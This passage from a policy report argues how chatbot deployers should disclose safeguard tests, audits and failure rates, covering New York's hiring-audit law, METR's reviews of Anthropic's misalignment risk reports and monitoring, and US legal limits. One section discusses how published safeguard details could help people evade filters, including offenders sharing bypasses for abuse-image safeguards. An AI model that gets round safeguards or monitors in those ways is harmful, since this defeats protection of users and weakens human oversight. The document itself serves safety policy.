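Wright and colleagues thought that employers might be publishing mainly favourable audits, since only nine of the 386 ratios they found were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures don't contradict each other, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits, but many employers evidently did publish results that could hurt them.

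The city did little to find the rest. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible agency waited for complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Agency staff found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. That may not help much, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, much as the waiter in New York never saw the chatbot's advice about his tips.

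### Making silence visible

A drafter can define coverage by facts that outsiders can check, such as the number of users and whether the chatbot gives advice when asked. A tester can check the second in a minute. Every company above the size threshold should then file one form a year, even if it only writes "not covered" and gives a reason. Failing to file would itself be a violation, and the regulator could spot it without knowing anything about the product.

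The forms should all go on one public website. The students in New York clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per employer and often still found nothing. Gerchick and colleagues, who are professional researchers, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year to find 44 reports from 31 organisations. Some employers or auditors had posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased it. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend a central repository, permanent copies, a format that software can read, and a version number for each tool. Without a version number, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed.

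An online form can also reject impossible answers. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to count when choosing the highest rate. A form that collected the raw numbers and calculated the ratio would have prevented this.

Raw numbers would also show how much data is missing. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 40 of 100 women advance, and another 50 applicants have not given their sex. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women could be from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150). If 50% of men advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this test, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The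 assumption is extreme, and a milder one gave 28%. Deployers that report failure rates by age will have the same problem, because many users never give their age. The form should therefore include a line for "age unknown".

An officer of the deployer should have to sign the form. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of listed US companies to certify their accounts personally, and a wilfully false certificate can lead to up to 20 years in prison. A deployer's officer could similarly certify that the report includes every registered test of the current version and that they know of no result that contradicts it. If OpenAI had been under this rule in April 2025, a careful officer would have asked the expert testers what they thought of the new model before signing. In a large company the officer will depend on what subordinates report, so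 the rule should also require the officer to name the people who ran the tests.

Penalties have to outweigh what a company saves by keeping quiet. New York's fine of up to $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for one violation. If the chance of being fined is 5%, silence costs about $27,000 on average. A company whose lawyers think that publishing a bad result would add $1 million to its legal costs will stay silent. In general, publishing is the cheaper choice only if

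*qF* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *C* is the expected cost of publishing. New York's law had a small *q* and, for anyone with a bad result, a large *C*. A compulsory form brings *q* close to 1 for companies that file nothing, and then a fine of a little over $1 million is enough. It does less about companies that file something false, which is why the regulator also needs to check a random sample of filings itself.

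The legislature can also reduce *C* by giving companies a legal benefit for filing, as Utah does with its defence for mental-health chatbots. The benefit should protect only the act of publishing. For example, courts could refuse to treat a published failure rate as proof of negligence on its own, while a user harmed by the chatbot could still sue over what it told them. The company would lose the protection if its filing was late or false.

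### What an auditor needs to see

New York left the content of its audits largely to the auditors. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect, or how to interpret it. Most employers license their tools from vendors, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the training data.

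Auditors filled these gaps in ways that the city's lawmakers probably did not want. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores were computer-generated random numbers. In another, artificial data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The rules also let employers pool their data, so an employer could post an audit that contained little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues think that reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, likely included results from the same analyses.

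The six-person firm could also post an audit of OpenAI's model as if it covered the sleep-coaching app. An audit, like a test, should count only if it covers the product that users get. The auditor should list any part controlled by someone else that the auditor could not examine.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system for the companies that train the most powerful models. It covers misuse and stolen models, as well as false medical information and the facilitation of self-harm. Auditors would interview staff and see private material such as training processes, records of decisions and a model's internal workings. They would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and the second uses more private information and relies less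 on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company.

The levels would help a hospital that currently can't tell a two-day review from a two-month one. A safeguard audit probably doesn't need the higher levels, but it should cover what outside testers cannot discover, such as whether the company ran ten tests and filed only one, or what it did after flagging the same person's messages for months. To check these things, the auditor needs the test logs, a sample of flagged cases with names removed, and a chance to question the people who handled those cases.

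Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. This suits chatbots better than the two-year cycle in Adam's Law. An audit of the crisis banner should lapse if the deployer replaces the classifier that triggers it, but not if the deployer only changes the colour of the screen.

Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from such a system. This is a reason to examine their estimate of how much auditing is necessary, but not to doubt their account of what an auditor needs to see.

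### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, reviewed one of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by pursuing aims that nobody gave them. This danger is very different from those of advice-giving AI, but the review is the best-documented case of an outsider comparing an AI company's private evidence with its public account.

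In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even careful readers of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

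Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But if Anthropic had used the veto, the public would probably never have heard of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw only the internal report, not the data behind it, so they could not check whether the report was complete.

The terms then improved. Akinai (2026) wrote in a Japanese news report that six METR staff had received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, describes a new rule that let Anthropic redact private information but let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily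 on the redacted material.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative in a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know it exists and that the conclusions rely on it. A rule for safeguard audits should copy this arrangement and also require the auditor to state whether the withheld material makes the safeguards look better or worse than the published part does, which is what a hospital would most want to know after reading the October review.

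A review can also lead a company to change its own report. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it is checking. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

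The October review contains findings unwelcome to Anthropic, so the ties did not stop METR from reporting them. His point about authority is stronger, because a company can let a voluntary arrangement lapse after one unfavorable report, and a less open company need never start one. A legal right of access would solve both problems. It could come with two safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend: public disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited.

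### Who pays the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, but a rule covering hundreds of deployers can't depend on non-profits with their own funds. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in India measured how much this matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors under the usual system kept reporting readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat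 some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

This is stronger evidence than any from Los Angeles, because the researchers assigned factories to the new system at random and measured pollution themselves. It doesn't show which changes mattered most, since most were introduced together. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, but a second auditor could rerun a sample of the staged conversations on the same version and see whether the failure rate was similar. The regulator could collect a fee from every deployer, assign the auditors itself, and stop using those whose results can't be reproduced.

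### What compliance costs

Few published figures deal with safeguards for chatbots. The European Commission made the closest official estimates in 2021 for its proposed AI Act, using a study by Andrea Renda and colleagues. The table compares these estimates with the effort that went into two pieces of work by outsiders.

| Item | Cost | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the Act's requirements for one high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 | European Commission |
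| Verifying that the system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 | European Commission |
| Setting up a quality-management system, for a company without one | €193,000 to €330,000 | Renda and colleagues |
| Assessing the pace of progress at Anthropic | About 28 weeks of one person's work | Calculated from Bot Mutiny's staffing figures |
| Paying 1,298 volunteers to test chatbots | About £2,900 | Bean and colleagues |

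The Commission made its estimates before ChatGPT existed, and it wanted the law to pass. The trade groups that call such rules ruinous have the opposite interest. The third number may be the most useful to a drafter because it is a fixed cost. A company pays roughly the same to set up its procedures whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. If each costs $300,000 a year, the total is about $160,000. A similar audit of ChatGPT would cost a small fraction of a cent for each of the 300 million people who bring it health questions each week. For the sleep-coaching app, with 100,000 users, it would cost $1.60 per user, which might be more than the firm earns from many of them.

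Splitting the audit would reduce this cost without exempting small firms. Adam's Law exempts them for now. One auditor would examine OpenAI's model training once, and every company that rents the model could rely on the result. A second auditor would test only what the small firm controls, using a shared set of conversations.

The regulator does not need to test every small firm every year either. If there are 500 small firms and it audits 50 of them at random each year, with a short audit costing $20,000, the annual total would be $1 million, or $2,000 for each of the 500 firms. No firm would know in advance whether it would be audited, so all 500 would have a reason to keep their filings accurate.

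## Limits on what can be required

In the United States, a company could ask a court to block any of the disclosures proposed so far, because requiring a company to publish something compels speech, which the First Amendment limits.

### Three tests for compelled speech

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, a government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test when a court applies it.

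The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), also covers commercial speech, which roughly means speech about something for sale. The government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law demands no more than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech, and the government rarely wins because it must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

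Courts used to apply the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses. That changed after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California law requiring notices in crisis pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies can now argue that even an accurate statement falls outside the lenient test if its subject is contested.

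The table shows the Ninth Circuit's rulings since then, most of which are preliminary. This federal appeals court matters most here because it covers five of the twelve states with chatbot laws: California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington.

| What the law required | Year | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone shops had to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines | 2019 | Lenient | Allowed |
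| Social media companies had to report how they handle categories such as hate speech | 2024 | Strict | Blocked |
| Online services had to report the risks their products pose to children | 2024 | Strict | Blocked |
| Large companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | 2026 | Intermediate | Allowed |
| The same companies had to report emissions by suppliers and others they do not control | 2026 | Strict | Blocked |
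| Large companies had to report their climate-related financial risks | 2026 | Strict | Blocked |

In the social media case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the judges suggested that California could make companies publish their terms of service and existing content policies. But the state had also chosen the categories of content that companies had to address, including racism, misinformation and radicalisation, and the judges thought this forced companies to take positions on politically charged subjects.

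The controversy can also be scientific. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

The climate decision of 9 November 2026 is the most useful for a drafter. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block both laws (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated a company's own emissions as facts that investors could use, but the financial risk reports as predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The court put disclosures of suppliers' emissions outside commercial speech because they concerned other companies' conduct, and noted that companies would often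 have to estimate those emissions from industry averages.

### xAI's lawsuit and the chatbot laws

The main test for AI is AB 2013, a California law on training data. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI, which makes Grok, sued. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports the company's argument that the law compels speech and forces it to give up trade secrets.

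Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a model's training included certain medical data. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has mostly reserved the lenient test for misleading advertisements. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

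xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The company argued that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California called the required information "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could nullify other transparency laws too. The climate decision makes that less likely, since a developer's training data is also a fact about its own business. But xAI could still persuade the court that the summaries don't help anyone choose.

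No company seems to have sued over a chatbot law in 2026. In April, xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act, which is separate from the state's chatbot law, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

Lawsuits over health warnings on social media are a closer parallel. Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025) reports that a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked Colorado's warning requirement in November 2025. NetChoice, the trade association that won the case, has since challenged similar laws in California and New York. According to its complaint, quoted in Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, companies would have "to speak the state's preferred message".

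*The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that such warnings are unconstitutional because they express the government's subjective view. A compulsory notice that chatbots harm mental health would invite the same argument. The proposed asthma warning would be easier to defend, because its figure comes from the deployer's own test and its advice about calling an ambulance is undisputed.

### A protocol, a failure rate and an opinion

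Suppose that a state wants deployers to publish their crisis protocol, a measured failure rate, and an opinion on how risky their product is.

A requirement to disclose the protocol is the most likely of the three to survive a court challenge. The deployer only has to describe what it already does, much as it would in disclosing its existing content policies, which the judges in *X Corp.* said a state could require. Few people would call it controversial to refer a suicidal user to a hotline. The requirement would be harder to defend if the legislature also made the deployer disclose its approach to subjects such as misinformation.

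Requiring deployers to disclose a failure rate is somewhat riskier, though it resembles requiring a company to disclose its own emissions. The rate measures how the deployer's product has performed, and buyers can use it. A court would probably apply the intermediate test, so the outcome would depend on how carefully the legislature wrote the duty and what evidence it collected.

The rule should define failure as something a tester can observe, such as a reply that doesn't give a crisis number. Deciding whether a reply was harmful may require an opinion. Where only clinicians can judge a reply, the rule should refer to written criteria, so that the deployer can report a score without having to endorse a view.

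Each company should report only on what it controls. If the six-person sleep-coaching firm had to report on OpenAI's training, it would have to rely on estimates, much as companies do when they report their suppliers' emissions. The state should require OpenAI to report on that training instead.

The state also needs evidence that someone will use the figure. A company's lawyers would probably point out that the US government repealed its model-card rule for hospital software partly for lack of such evidence. The state could cite the hospitals that asked to keep the cards and the trials in which a drug facts box improved people's choices. It should put this evidence on record before passing the law. In the climate case, California also argued that its laws would prevent misleading claims, but the court found too little support for this in the record.

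Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. A failure rate can make a product look harmful, but a hospital learns far more from it than from a protocol, so the extra legal risk is worth taking.

A duty to publish an opinion on the product's risk would probably fail because it would require a prediction and a value judgement, as the climate risk reports did. Having the company send its opinion to the regulator in confidence would not help. The Ninth Circuit blocked the reporting duty in California's law on risks to children even though the law kept the companies' reports confidential. For the same reason, the risk assessments that Adam's Law requires may be the part of that law most open to challenge, even though the public will not see them.

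The state can express an opinion itself. The First Amendment does not prevent a regulator from rating chatbots on its own website, using the failure rates that deployers must report.

Putting each duty in its own section, and stating that the others survive without it, would limit the damage if a court rejected one. After the climate decision, a trial court has to decide whether California's rule on suppliers' emissions can be separated from the rest of that law. If it can't, Morrison Foerster expects California to lose the whole law, including the part the Ninth Circuit allowed.

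The second is to list what a disclosure must contain. xAI complained that "high-level summary" was too vague, but Judge Bernal found that the list of topics following the phrase probably made the duty clear enough. SB 243 doesn't define "details on the protocol", so it is more open to that complaint.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, a state rule even if the rule satisfies the First Amendment. Congress can pre-empt state laws, but a president can't do it by executive order alone.

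President Trump's order of December 2025 therefore worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The commission regulates communications networks, and its authority to set such a standard is doubtful. The order also called for legislation to pre-empt state AI laws other than those on child safety, so Adam's Law might survive even if a rule protecting adults would not.

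A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Depending on how "development" was defined, the bill could have pre-empted state-law duties on OpenAI as the trainer of a model but not those on the sleep-coaching firm.

AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and plan many AI bills. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Any bill must also survive a possible veto, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will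 lead to light regulation. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) concludes that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

The most plausible compromise is a national standard in exchange for limits on state laws. The standard's effect on disclosure would depend on whether it set a floor, which would let states require more, or a ceiling, which would not. A ceiling that required only a published protocol would stop states from requiring deployers to disclose failure rates. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill in the House, mainly concerns training data and would not require that disclosure.

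A state can't do much about this, but it could model its disclosure form on whatever federal standard seems likely, so that companies have less reason to ask Congress for relief. A federal disclosure law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Helping people evade safeguards

Companies can reasonably object that a detailed account of a safeguard would help people get past it. If a deployer published the exact words that trigger its filter, anyone could avoid them. A table of failure rates could also steer people towards the least protected model.

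The danger of disclosure is greatest where people work together to defeat safeguards. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss the use of AI to produce images of child sexual abuse. Offenders share ways around safeguards, while developers usually publish only high-level descriptions of the safeguards. Secrecy has not stopped the offenders, though more detail might have helped them. Outsiders can't simply test these safeguards, because deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States, even for research. Kale and colleagues want governments to arrange secure testing by vetted institutions.

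Most safeguards on advice have no such opponents. Nobody can exploit the fact that a chatbot understates the urgency of asthma attacks, and people with asthma could be safer for knowing it. The same is true of a crisis banner that fails to appear. The deployer can publish these failure rates in full, along with what the safeguard covers, and withhold the word lists and thresholds.

Disclosures about refusals need more care. Suppose a chatbot reliably refuses to give self-harm instructions in every language but one. Parents who speak that language need to know, but publishing the gap would also help someone looking for the instructions. The deployer could publish the overall refusal rate at once and give the breakdown by language to the regulator and vetted researchers. It would then have a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to fix the fault before the breakdown became public. Software companies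 often get a similar period to fix a security flaw. Without a deadline, a company could withhold any embarrassing figure indefinitely by calling it a security risk.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that AB 2013 would destroy the value of its secrets by making them public. Judge Bernal found the claim too abstract to justify suspending the law, according to PPC Land (2026). A company would have a better case if it identified a particular secret and showed how the disclosure would reveal it.

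In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given the government, some under a law that promised confidentiality and some under a later law that allowed disclosure. The Court held that publishing data submitted under the first law could be a taking of property, but that publishing data submitted under the later law was not, because Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted the data. A disclosure rule should therefore state from the start which items the regulator will publish, and promise confidentiality only for items the regulator intends to keep secret.

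Drug and device regulators disclose how a product works in patients but not how the company makes it. After approving a drug, the FDA can release the safety and effectiveness data but withholds manufacturing methods and the exact formula. A drug label lists the inactive ingredients, but usually not their amounts. For a high-risk device, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence and keeps the manufacturing and quality-control methods confidential. It also removes patients' names from reports of harm.

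A chatbot's training process, filter code and full standing instructions correspond to manufacturing methods. A failure rate is more like a trial result. A rival might quote it in an advertisement but could not use it to copy the product.

Companies will sometimes ask to withhold more than they should. The rule should make them give a reason for each item, let the regulator decide, and require the regulator to publish a list of what it withheld. Readers would then at least know what was missing, as they did with the redactions in METR's review of Anthropic.

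### Three levels of access

Information should be public unless the deployer shows that publishing it would reveal a trade secret, expose a user or help people evade a safeguard. Restricted information would go to auditors and vetted researchers who agree to keep it confidential. Regulator-only information would need an exemption from public records laws, and the regulator would need staff who can understand it.

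| Subject | Public | Restricted | Regulator-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Model and version, uses not tested, changes, and a summary of the instructions | Full instructions, and access to earlier versions | Training methods and filter code, when an investigation needs them |
| Safeguards | What each one covers, what triggers it, and the crisis protocol | Which filters were running during a test | Exact thresholds and word lists |
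| Test results | Registered plans, failure rates, false alarms and refusal rates | Breakdown of failed refusals, until the deadline for repairs | Prompts that reliably defeat a safeguard |
| Test conversations | Retired conversations | Conversations still in use, held by an outside body | Retired conversations that would still help someone obtain dangerous instructions |
| Incidents | Date, type, product version, number of relevant users, and time to fix | Conversations with names removed, on a secure system | Reports that identify a person |
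| Overall risk | The regulator's own rating | The auditor's detailed findings | None |
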